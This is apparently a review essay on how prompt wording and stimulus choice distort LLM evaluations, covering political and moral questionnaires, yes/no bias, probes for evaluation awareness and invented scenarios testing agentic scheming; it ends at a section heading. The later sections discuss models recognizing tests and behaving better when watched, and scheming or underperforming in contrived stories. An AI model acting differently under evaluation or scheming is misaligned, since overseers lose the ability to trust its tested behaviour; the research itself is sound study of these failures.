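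When a benchmark has no more questions to add, using several wordings reduces error more than repeating one. With 200 questions and wordings that differ by two points, the standard error is about 3.5 points for one wording and 2.7 for five. Running the same wording five times can't bring it below 3.2. Messing found a similar pattern in simulations with the MMLU data, where repeated runs of one prompt gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan that added questions first and then wordings. With more calls, that plan had about half the error of one that used a single prompt.

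Using more prompt wordings can't correct an error that they all share. In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026), 16 language models rated mathematics lessons from transcripts, using several kinds of prompt. Hardy and Kim treated models and prompts as random factors and compared the ratings with how much the teachers' students had learned. The choice of model and prompt reliably explained only 15% of the error. The models agreed with one another more than with expert human raters, and combining their ratings worsened the match with student learning.

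## Political and moral questionnaires given to language models

Researchers can tell when a new template makes a model do worse on a benchmark because the questions have correct answers, but political and moral questionnaires have no answer key. If a model agrees with a statement in one wording and disagrees in another, neither answer is a mistake, and researchers have to decide what each shows about the model. Yet they often give a model a questionnaire meant for people, usually in a single format, and conclude that it "leans left" or "values" one thing over another.

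### The Political Compass Test

The Political Compass Test consists of 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose one of four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Their answers place them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues found 12 articles that had given this test to language models. Ten used prompts meant to make the model pick an option, and none had conclusively shown that its results held when the wording changed.

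Röttger and colleagues first gave the test to ten models without forcing an answer. Four of the models never chose an option, and even the most compliant one, a version of Mistral 7B, chose one for only 76% of the statements. In a sample of 100 responses where the model chose no option, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion in 95 and gave arguments for both sides in 63.

The team then added increasingly forceful instructions, ending with one in which the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 then chose an option for at least 81% of the statements, while GPT-4 still hardly ever did. Llama 2 complied with plain instructions but stopped complying when the prompt mentioned bad consequences. A model's position on the compass therefore describes its answers under a particular kind of pressure, which affects each model differently.

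The next test used ten versions of the opening question, such as one asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass with all ten. But GPT-3.5 moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4), farther than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own website. It gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements. So the wording affected how far left the models scored, but not whether they scored left of centre.

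Finally, the team asked for free text, such as a blog post taking a clear stance on the statement. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing with 19 statements, and Mistral with 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing with any statement. Most of the changes made the models look more right-wing and more libertarian, but this may have little to do with politics. A model that disagrees more often in free text will appear to move right if most of the statements it used to agree with were left-wing.

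*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test as a consistent basis for comparing models, citing evidence that models lean the same way on various questionnaires. That evidence supports the broad claim, since the other questionnaires use different statements. But if all the questionnaires require a choice from fixed options, consistent results across them can't show that the lean would appear when the models write essays.

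### Surveys of cultural values

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested three assumptions behind similar claims about culture: that a model's values stay the same when the format of the questions changes, that its values on a few issues predict its values on others, and that a prompt can make it answer like people from a particular country. They used five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

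One study tested the stability of models' answers using 180 survey questions with responses from 15 countries. It reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the models' answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. A researcher who used only one format could therefore place a model closer to the wrong country just because of that format.

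They also had the models rate 600 pairs of cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist. Ratings changed significantly on three of six cultural dimensions when the model had a different role (hiring manager, job applicant or career coach), on three when it had to give reasons first, and on five when the rating scale had a different number of points. Some of these prompt changes are substantive. A career coach and a hiring manager might reasonably look for different things in a letter, and Messing would treat a request for reasoning as a separate condition. Reversing the options is a cleaner test because it can't change what the question means.

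To test the second assumption, Khan and colleagues had the models answer a 24-question survey as people from 65 countries, then grouped the countries by their scores on the six dimensions. Groups based on only a few dimensions matched those based on all six little better than chance. The same was true of survey answers from real people, so the result doesn't show that models are less coherent than people. It is, however, a good reason not to sum up a culture from one or two dimensions.

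For the third, they asked the models to answer as people from each of the 15 countries. With a prompt from earlier research, the average distance between a model's answers and a country's was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. With a software-optimized prompt, it was 1.94 times. Part of the gap between models and countries may arise because national averages tend to lie close together, while a model picks one option for each question. A typical citizen's answers would therefore also be farther from the averages than the averages are from one another.

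### Forced choices between outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, concluded almost the opposite, that large models have coherent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed pairs of these to 23 models and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, A or B. To allow for framing effects, they presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

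They then fitted a model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If the choices were inconsistent, no set of utilities would predict them well. Predictions improved as models got larger. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, occurred in fewer than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models, whereas random choices would produce them 25% of the time. There was also some evidence from another format. When a question allowed a free answer, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

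Mazeika and colleagues also calculated exchange rates between human lives in different countries. They fitted the utility of N lives in a country as a·ln(N) + b, then found the numbers of lives in two countries that had equal utility. By this measure, one life in Japan had about the same utility for GPT-4o as ten in the United States.

If two countries have the same a, one life in the first is worth exp((b₁ − b₂)/a) lives in the second. When a model's choices depend little on the number of lives, a is small, and even a slight preference between countries produces a large exchange rate. "Ten American lives for one Japanese life" may therefore overstate how strongly the model's choices favor one country.

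Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison of countries with GPT-4o, using a four-point scale with no neutral option and a five-point scale with one. On the four-point scale, some countries again ranked above others. On the five-point scale, the model chose "no preference" every time, so all 11 countries had the same score.

They conclude that such preferences are largely a product of how researchers ask for them. They are right if the exchange rates are meant to describe what GPT-4o says when it can decline to choose. But a consistent ranking under forced choice is still a fact about the model, and Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny having such a preference when asked directly. The ranking would matter in practice if it predicted decisions in other tasks, such as dividing an aid budget between countries, but neither team tested whether it does.

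Swapping the order of the options also leaves most of the format unchanged. The 500 outcomes are a large sample of stimuli, but the main experiment put them all into the same question. Consistency across outcomes is strong evidence that the model answers that question stably, but weaker evidence about how it would answer other questions.

### Saying no and doing nothing

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports the effect of wording as a finding in its own right. Its first study gave 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems about cooperation to four models and a representative sample of 285 Americans. As Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. They also tended to answer "no" even when the researchers reworded a question so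 that "no" meant the opposite.

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* describes a dilemma in which you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. The question can be worded as "Do you leave the call to help?" or "Do you stay on the call instead of helping?", and answering "no" to both is contradictory. In everyday situations like this, adapted from a Reddit forum, people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points on average between the two wordings. The models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

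Another study compared versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot had both biases, while the base version and one trained on data from psychology experiments had neither. This suggests that chatbot training can cause the biases, but testing one family of models can't show how often it does.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, expected that models might agree too readily, as people sometimes do in surveys, but found that they tended to answer "no" whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral choices, and concluded that earlier findings about those choices did not hold up.

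### Noise and properties of a model

A framing effect is a property of the model if it goes in the same direction across many questions, including new ones, but it is noise if its direction changes unpredictably from question to question and it averages out over enough questions and wordings. Researchers can't distinguish the two by repeating the same prompt. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", and disagreed when asked for its "view". At a temperature of zero, it would probably give the same two answers every time. But unless asking for "thoughts" has a similar effect on other statements, the difference is noise in a measurement of the model's politics.

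A model's tendency to answer "no" is an error to cancel out if someone wants to know whether the model approves of assisted dying, but it may be the most important result if they are deciding whether to use the model as an adviser.

A researcher can estimate both quantities from a pair of opposite questions. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, uses

stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

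bias = p₊ − p₋

where p₊ is the probability that the model supports an action when "yes" means support, and p₋ is the probability when "no" means support. Suppose a model says "no" 70% of the time both when the question is whether it approves of an action and when the question is whether it opposes it. Then p₊ is 0.3 and p₋ is 0.7, so its stance is 0 and its bias is −0.4. A researcher who asked only the first question would conclude that the model disapproves.

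Huang put 20 dilemmas to ten recent models in 23 configurations, making more than 1.35 million calls. He also varied the order of the options to separate the effect of the word "yes" or "no" from the effect of its position. When he replaced the words with neutral labels such as A and B, he found a third effect, a preference for affirming whatever the question proposes, whether that is approving or opposing.

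| Model, without extra reasoning | Bias in an ordinary yes-or-no test | Part due to the word | Part due to position | Preference for affirming, with neutral labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | 0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0.42 |

Negative numbers in the middle columns mean a pull towards "no" or towards the last option. The two Claude rows are based on fewer usable answers than planned. GPT-5.6-Luna would pass an ordinary test with reversed questions, but it had the largest preference for affirming of any configuration. A pull towards the word "no" may have hidden this preference in the yes-or-no format.

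Extra reasoning reduced the largest yes-or-no biases, by 0.70 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.31 for Haiku 4.5. For GPT-5.6-Luna, it barely changed the ordinary result but reduced the preference for affirming from 0.42 to 0.22.

Huang also measured each model's stance with 24 versions of a numerical rating instead of a yes-or-no question. A model's ratings of the same dilemma typically varied by only 0.10 to 0.21 between versions, on a scale from −1 to 1. For 21 configurations, he asked for a decision in free text and had judge models classify it. The two judges agreed on 99.3% of the responses they both scored, and the classifications had a median correlation of 0.87 with the numerical ratings. These models therefore have fairly stable stances on the dilemmas, but a single yes-or-no question can still measure them very poorly.

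This helps to reconcile the evidence for coherent preferences with the evidence for fragile ones. In Huang's model, the probability of supporting an action is

p± = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ ± m)/s))

where θ is the model's stance, m is how far the wording shifts it, and s is how gradually its answers change from one side to the other. Suppose m and s are both 0.2. On a dilemma where the model is undecided (θ = 0), the two wordings give 73% and 27%, a gap of 46 points. On one where it has a firm view (θ = 0.8), they give 99% and 95%. The model is equally susceptible in both cases, but a questionnaire full of easy questions would make it look robust.

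### How the choice of dilemmas changes the result

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, measured how much the selection of dilemmas matters. They wrote two versions of each of 657 dilemmas, reversing what happens if the person does nothing. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend will kill it to end its suffering either if the driver says so or unless the driver objects, depending on the version. A model shows omission bias if it chooses to do nothing in both versions, even though the deer is left suffering in the first and dies in the second.

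They then kept the 218 dilemmas on which a language model reached opposite conclusions when it played different kinds of moral philosopher, such as a utilitarian and a Kantian. Across eight models, the average rate of omission bias was about 30% on these dilemmas, 17% on a random draw from all 657, and 12% on a random draw from those they rejected. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of five models they tested separately, the rate was 18% on the chosen dilemmas and 8% on a random draw.

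Lee and colleagues sensibly chose contested dilemmas to detect the bias. But 30% is an overestimate of the rate for moral questions in general, even within the larger collection. That collection isn't a random sample of real moral questions either, since it came from an existing set of deliberately ambiguous scenarios.

The design also confounds a preference for inaction with a preference for the word "no", because doing nothing always means answering "no". However, Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to both versions in only 18% of the pairs, whereas Huang found that it nearly always rejected both approving and opposing when it did not reason first. The settings may have differed, but the contrast suggests that even a strong, consistent bias towards "no" can depend on the type of question.

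Lee and colleagues also tried four prompts intended to reduce omission bias. Asking the models to think step by step cut its average rate from 30% to 14%, but the opposite error, acting in both versions, rose from 6% to 14%. Asking them to imagine the reverse situation raised omission bias to 57%.

### Political prompts from real users

After the Political Compass study, Röttger and colleagues recommended testing models on the kinds of requests that users are likely to make. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*, did this for writing assistance, such as requests for essays, speeches and poems. They built their prompts in stages:

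1. They collected the opening messages of conversations from five datasets of real chatbot use, 1.77 million in all. After removing messages in other languages and obviously irrelevant ones, they had about 408,000.
2. GPT-4 identified 32,100 messages about political issues. Software grouped similar messages, and the researchers removed groups such as spam and very toxic requests. They drew one issue from each remaining group, giving 212.
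3. GPT-4 also picked out 8,700 requests for help with writing. Four annotators replaced the topic in each suitable request with a placeholder and removed any slant, but kept the user's spelling, as in "write me a poeem about [ISSUE]". This gave 3,916 different templates.
4. The researchers combined every template with every issue in a neutral, a positive and a negative form. This produced 3,916 × 212 × 3 = 2,490,576 prompts.

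This is stimulus sampling by a stated procedure, and the population is definite, since it consists of the requests in those datasets.

They tested eight models with 1,000 of the templates and generated five responses to each prompt. Llama 3.1 70B classified the stance of each response. It sometimes confused strong and mild positions but almost never mistook support for opposition. With neutral wording, every model took the same stance in at least half of its responses on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 issues, and its consistent stance was for or against on 111 and neutral on 69.

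The eight models were also very similar. They differed most clearly on Chinese politics, where Qwen, a Chinese model, was less critical than the others. When asked for a positive or negative text, the models usually wrote one, but they often added points from the other side. They were worse at writing against an issue that they supported by default.

The evidence for a partisan lean is narrower because Röttger and colleagues could match only 20 issues to votes by self-described Democrats and Republicans on a political website. The models were closer to the Democrats on 17 of the 20. Thousands of templates make the result for each issue precise but don't add issues. Even if the 20 were a random sample of American political issues, the 95% interval for the share on which models are closer to Democrats would run from about 62% to 97%. The researchers say it is unclear whether these issues are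 representative.

Another limit is that the test counts each different template once, however many users wrote it, and weights every issue equally. It also pairs templates with issues that users may never have combined, such as a comic rap about a war. The averages therefore describe responses to a balanced set of realistic prompts rather than the texts that users receive. To estimate averages for those texts, a researcher would have to weight each combination by how often people request it.

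### The companies' own tests

In late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of political bias that used prompts they had constructed for the purpose. OpenAI used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that ranged from a charged liberal wording to a charged conservative one. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs of prompts, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task. Each pair contained similar requests from opposite sides, such as one to argue for the Democratic approach to health care and one to argue for the Republican approach.

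OpenAI's prompt set can show whether a charged question draws a more slanted answer than a neutral one, and Anthropic's can show whether a model helps both sides equally well. A model could help both sides equally well and still favour one whenever a user asks for an essay without specifying a position. The neutral prompts in IssueBench measure this kind of bias.

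## Prompts used to detect evaluation awareness

Benchmarks and questionnaires measure what a model writes. Researchers also try to measure what happens inside it, and prompts affect those measurements too. One thing they study is *evaluation awareness*, a model's internal or stated recognition that someone is testing it.

A model that recognized a safety test and behaved better than it would in ordinary use would look safer than it is. Developers often check for this by counting how often a model says it may be in a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute that show the weakness of such counts. Claude Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned evaluation 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when the institute asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations,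 compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5.

Asking the model also has a drawback, because the question itself suggests a test. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for signs that the model recognized a test in its *activations*, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as it processes text.

### From activations to a score

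The method has five steps:

1. Run the model on prompts that indicate a test, and average its activations at one layer.
2. Do the same with prompts that indicate ordinary use.
3. Subtract the second average from the first. The result is a *probe direction*, which should point from "ordinary use" towards "test".
4. Take new prompts, some from tests and some from real users, and calculate how far the activations for each one lie along the direction.
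5. Calculate the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt lies farther along the direction than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

Researchers repeat this for every layer and usually report the best one. Nguyen and colleagues tried six sets of contrasting materials on one model, Llama 3.3 70B. One set paired the answers "yes" and "no" to a question about whether the model knew it was being evaluated. The six resulting directions had AUROCs from 0.642 to 0.829 on the same new prompts, so the choice of materials affected the AUROC even within one model.

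### Opposite trends with model size

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 15 models ranging in size from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. They reported that the score rises predictably with size, and that researchers could use the trend to forecast the behaviour of larger models. If so, safety tests will become less trustworthy as models grow.

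Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 models from three families and found no such rise. In the Gemma 2 family, the AUROC fell from 0.756 for the 2-billion-parameter model to 0.586 for the 27-billion-parameter model. In Qwen 2.5, it rose, fell and then partly recovered. The 11 published scores correlate with the logarithm of model size at about −0.55.

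In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) argues that an unstated choice in the method, the wording of the prompt, could produce either trend. There are many ways to tell a model that it is in a test, and the method does not specify which to use. A study that uses only one wording treats the prompt as a fixed factor, which is the mistake Clark found in research on words.

### Thirty-six pairs of framings

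Noël wrote six introductions that describe a test and six that describe ordinary use. In one of the test introductions, human supervisors are watching the session for unusual behaviour. The ordinary-use introductions include a private chat with an ordinary person, a request from an app and a step in a job for a waiting user. The same task text followed every introduction, so only the introduction could make the directions differ. Pairing each test introduction with each ordinary-use one gave 36 pairs, and therefore 36 directions for each model.

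The main analysis used four Qwen 2.5 models and 400 scoring prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which the earlier studies also used. The score was the AUROC's distance from 0.5 at the best layer, so a score of 0.19 means an AUROC of 0.69 or 0.31. The table shows the results with the test framing fixed to the one about supervisors.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Step in a job | Request from an app | Private chat |
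| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.170 | 0.158 | 0.242 |
| 1.5 | 0.176 | 0.170 | 0.187 |
| 3 | 0.189 | 0.247 | 0.186 |
| 7 | 0.217 | 0.130 | 0.188 |
| Correlation with log of size | +0.94 | −0.02 | −0.82 |

A researcher using the first deployment framing would conclude that larger models are more aware of tests, but would conclude the opposite using the third. Across all 36 pairs, the correlations ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative.

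Correlations based on four models can easily be noise. To check, Noël repeatedly split the scoring prompts into halves and calculated the trend for each framing pair in each half. The trends in the two halves correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after adjusting for each half having fewer prompts. A framing pair therefore gives much the same trend with new scoring prompts, but it might not with new models, since a framing could suit the largest of these four for reasons unrelated to size.

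The directions also differed between framing pairs. Two directions from the same framing pair but different task texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means identical. Directions from different framing pairs averaged only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. If all the framings had captured a single internal sense of being in a test, the directions should have been much closer.

### Why more scoring prompts hardly help

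Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores. The generalizability coefficient, the share of variance in averaged scores that reflects real differences between models, was 0.018 for a study with one framing pair. It would rise to only 0.021 with unlimited scoring prompts, but to 0.541 with unlimited framing pairs and the existing scoring prompts.

The table of scores shows why. The 7-billion model comes first with one deployment framing and last with another. More scoring prompts would make each number more precise, but the models' ranking would still change from column to column. Averaging across the columns brings the models closer together, to between 0.178 and 0.207. Over all 36 pairs, the four averages differ by at most 0.023, whereas the scores that Manek published for the same four models differ by up to 0.102.

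This is a *model-by-prompt interaction*, in which different prompts favour different models. The formula for the coefficient is:

coefficient = M / (M + MP/k + MI/n + R/(kn))

M is the variance between models, MP is the model-by-prompt variance, MI is the variance from models differing in which scoring prompts they separate well, and R is the residual. The study has k framing pairs and n blocks of 100 scoring prompts. The formula leaves out variation from framings that raise every model's score equally, because it doesn't affect comparisons between models.

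The published coefficients imply roughly MP = 46, MI = 3.4 and R = 31 when M is set to 1. One framing pair and 400 scoring prompts then give

1 / (1 + 46 + 3.4/4 + 31/4) = 1/55.6 = 0.018

As n grows, the last two terms disappear but the 46 stays, leaving 1/47, or 0.021. As k grows, the 46 and the residual disappear, leaving 1/1.85, or about 0.541. The same components give these coefficients for other designs:

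| Framing pairs | Scoring prompts | Coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 400 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 400 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 400 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 0.64 |

A common target for the coefficient is 0.80. With 400 scoring prompts, the coefficient can't reach that target for these four models, however many framings a researcher uses, because the models differ so little on average. Noël calculates that about nine framing pairs would be enough if models really differed as much as the published scores suggest. That assumption is generous, since the published differences may come largely from the prompt. For another family, OLMo-2, the estimated components led to a similar figure of ten pairs.

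The simple formula also treats the 36 pairs as independent, although they reuse the same 12 introductions. If the analysis accounts for this reuse, 56 different test framings are needed, so nine is best read as a minimum.

The blog post *Hidden Evaluation Awareness* provides a separate example of the interaction. It examines an instruction that asks the model to guess whether a text comes from testing or deployment. Nguyen and colleagues included this instruction when building the direction but not when scoring new prompts, while Chaudhary and colleagues included it both times. In the Gemma 3 family, including the instruction when building the direction lowered the 1-billion-parameter model's score and substantially raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score.

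### Unstated choices in the software

Even with a fixed prompt, anyone repeating one of these studies has to decide details that the published descriptions leave open, such as which layers to search, whether to drop blank tokens before averaging, whether to shorten long prompts and how to encode line breaks. Noël wrote 12 versions of the software, all consistent with the same published description. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other source in that analysis. During the project, line endings that had survived a file conversion reversed the sign of a main result.

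### A direction with no information about tests

The scoring prompts also differ in format. The test prompts are artificial multiple-choice questions, while the ordinary ones are requests from real users. A simple classifier based only on which words each prompt contained separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "would" indicated a test, while "write" and "message" indicated a real request. A direction that responds to multiple-choice wording could therefore score well without representing tests.

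Noël tested how well a meaningless direction would score, using the question pairs Manek had released. For each pair, the software randomly chose which answer to subtract from the other, so the resulting direction had no consistent connection with testing. It then searched for the best layer as usual. Across four Qwen 2.5 models and two prompt layouts, these control directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the published score was 0.190, and the controls averaged 0.220 with one layout and 0.203 with the other.

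One of the four models beat its control by two standard deviations with the first layout, and two others did so with the second. The released code contains both layouts but doesn't record which one produced the published numbers.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, found a related fault in probes trained to tell benchmark questions from chat messages. When a language model rewrote real users' requests in a benchmark format, such as multiple choice, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. A second probe, trained on both formats in both categories, misclassified only 7.2%. However, the users' requests in both formats came from a single collection of chats, so the second probe may partly have learned to recognize that collection. The experiment also used only one model.

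### What happened to the two published claims

The upward trend that Chaudhary and colleagues reported remained after the only correction Noël could apply. Choosing the best of many layers raises the score even for a meaningless direction, which could create a trend if larger models gained more from the search. Subtracting an estimate of that gain reduced the correlation between score and model size only from 0.600 to 0.561. Noël couldn't run the test with control directions, because it would have required running all 15 models, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters. The trend also still depends on a single set of contrasting materials. It hasn't been shown to hold with other materials, which is the most important test for the argument about prompts.

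Manek's main claim was that the best layer moves from late in small models to early in large ones. Noël concluded that the data can't establish this. Many layers score almost equally well, so choosing a different sample of items can change which one scores highest. The best layer moved across 26% of the model's depth in the median case and 83% in the most extreme case. The reported shift in Qwen 2.5 is larger, from 97% of the way through the 3-billion-parameter model to 2% of the way through the 14-billion-parameter one. It may be real, but a single best layer for each model is weak evidence for it.

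Noël also attributes the disagreement about size to the choice of prompt, but the experiment shows only that framings can produce both signs, not that they did so in these two studies. Both studies appear to have used the same 203 question pairs from Nguyen and colleagues, so the wording of those pairs probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The instruction to guess between testing and deployment might explain it, or the layout of the prompt might.

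A simpler explanation is that the two studies included different models. Chaudhary and colleagues also tested Qwen 2.5 and found that its scores didn't rise with model size, and Manek later found the same. Chaudhary and colleagues excluded the family from their main analysis because its scores were unusual and Qwen models had reportedly seen some benchmark material. Noël found that the smaller Qwen models outscored the larger ones with 18 of the 36 framing pairs. Contamination should have appeared with every framing, so a small model's high score with one prompt isn't enough to diagnose it.

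Two of the released score files also have their layers and items swapped, and correcting this reverses the sign of a published trend. Noël reports contacting both groups about the problem, but neither seems to have published a reply.

Singh and Chaudhary (2026), one of whom was in the first group, still cite the upward trend in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, but they found that small models rely heavily on format. When models with fewer than 5 billion parameters explained why a prompt looked like a test, over 90% of their reasons concerned its format or artificial details. For models with around 12 billion parameters, the figure was about 60%. This suggests that a rising score could partly reflect a change in the cues models use.

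### Four small models and designed framings

The figures of 0.8% and 0.018 come from four models with at most 7 billion parameters, and four models give only a rough estimate of how much models in general differ. Noël repeated the experiment with two more families:

| Family | Models | Range of correlations with size | Positive correlations | Variance due to the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
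| Qwen 2.5 | 4 | −0.99 to +0.94 | 58% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.62 to +1.00 | 67% | 3.2% |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.84 to +1.00 | 83% | 13.1% |

Changing the framing could reverse the trend in score with model size in all three families, but the share of variance due to the model was about 16 times as large in OLMo-2 as in Qwen 2.5. Most correlations between size and score were positive in each family, so the score may rise slightly with size on average. The evidence for this is weak because the 36 pairs share only 12 introductions.

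The framings were also designed rather than sampled from the prompts that researchers in this field write, and a more uniform set would probably have produced less variation. Noël replies that both published correlations fall within the range from the experiment. But that range covers about 96% of all possible correlations, so almost any result would have fallen within it.

### Separating prompts and recognizing tests

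Noël makes no claim about whether models recognize tests, and they may well do so even if this method measures it badly. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 seemed largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use in its internal representations, although the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

Other experiments suggest that probe directions have some connection with the concept. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built directions from 16 pairs of prompts. In one pair, for example, one prompt said that the model was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. In all six models tested, the best layer separated benchmark prompts from user chats with an AUROC above 0.7. A prompt's score barely predicted whether the model would mention being in a test. But three of the models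 mentioned being in a test more often when the researchers pushed activations towards the "test" end of the direction.

Donnelly and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it judged that it was in an evaluation. The symbol gave them a label for each individual prompt, which earlier studies lacked. They then tested four directions built from different contrasting prompts, including the 16 pairs. The median AUROCs for predicting the symbol were between 0.45 and 0.56, about what guessing would give. Yet pushing the activations along the direction from the 16 pairs increased how often the model added the symbol on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 5% to 41%.

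The symbol is an imperfect label because the model added it to almost every question in MMLU, which looks like an exam, but rarely to harmful requests unless the prompt said they were part of an evaluation. The experiment therefore mostly tests whether the directions can predict when a model recognizes exam-like questions, which should be easier than predicting when it recognizes a realistic safety test.

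## Invented scenarios that test whether AI agents misbehave

Realistic safety tests are usually invented stories. Researchers tell a model that it works for a company, give it a task and some tools, and arrange events so that it could achieve more by deceiving someone or breaking a rule. They count how often it does. The scenario is the stimulus, and some of the best-known results come from only one or a few scenarios. Many of these tests are meant to detect *scheming*, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want.

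### The comparison with ape language

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and say they want better evidence because they take the risk seriously.

A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Researchers collected examples like this without working out how often apes would produce an impressive combination by chance. The field collapsed after Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they expected.

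Summerfield and colleagues see four similar faults in research on scheming. Much of the evidence is anecdotal, and many studies lack hypotheses and control conditions. The theory is too weak to specify what would count as scheming. Researchers also use mentalistic language, such as writing that a model is "pretending", when their experiments haven't established that the model has the necessary beliefs and intentions.

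The complaints about anecdotes and weak theory are partly about stimuli. An anecdote is one response to one scenario, often picked because it was striking. Without a clear theory of what causes a behaviour, researchers can easily write an elaborate plot that pushes a model towards it. Summerfield and colleagues say that the story in one well-known study put the model under strong pressure and ruled out other ways to reach its goal. The model's behaviour there is weak evidence of how it would act in less contrived situations.

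More scenarios would not fix the other faults. If researchers instruct a model to underperform on a test and it does, they need a control condition to tell whether it was scheming or just following instructions, no matter how many versions of the test they run. More scenarios also would not settle whether "pretending" is the right word for what the model did.

Sometimes a control requires a new scenario. Many scenarios give a model two conflicting aims, and researchers treat any wavering between them as a sign of danger. Summerfield and colleagues suggest trying a harmless version, in which the model is told to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. If it wavers just as much, the conflict explains the behaviour and the menacing plot is irrelevant. A Google DeepMind team found that one reported behaviour disappeared once the prompt made clear which instruction took priority.

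### What one scenario can establish

Researchers usually defend a single scenario by saying it shows that a behaviour can occur, not how often it does. Summerfield and colleagues quote one team that called its single example "an existence proof" and drew no conclusion about how likely the behaviour was in practice. A developer worried about the worst case may need only one example to justify a safeguard.

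Summerfield and colleagues reply that even the worst case needs replication. If a tennis player wrongly calls an opponent's serve out once, we can't tell from that call whether the player cheated or made a mistake.

Running the scenario again answers that objection but doesn't show how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. Suppose it misbehaves in 10 of 20 runs. The 95% confidence interval for its rate in that scenario is about 30% to 70%, but its rate in ordinary use could be almost anything, because that depends on how often similar situations arise. If one task in a million is similar, and the model misbehaves in half of those and none of the others, it will misbehave about once in every two million tasks. That could still matter for a model that handles billions of tasks.

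In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report how often each behaviour occurred in 20 runs per model in each scenario. They explain that their intervals show only how much the rate might change with another 20 runs. In their view, 20 runs can show that a behaviour recurs, but not which model is worst.

They also describe a problem that more runs wouldn't solve. They searched for scenarios that produced failures and adjusted the details while testing particular models, so a different model might have a low failure rate only because they hadn't found the version of the story that would make it fail.

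### Searching until a model misbehaves

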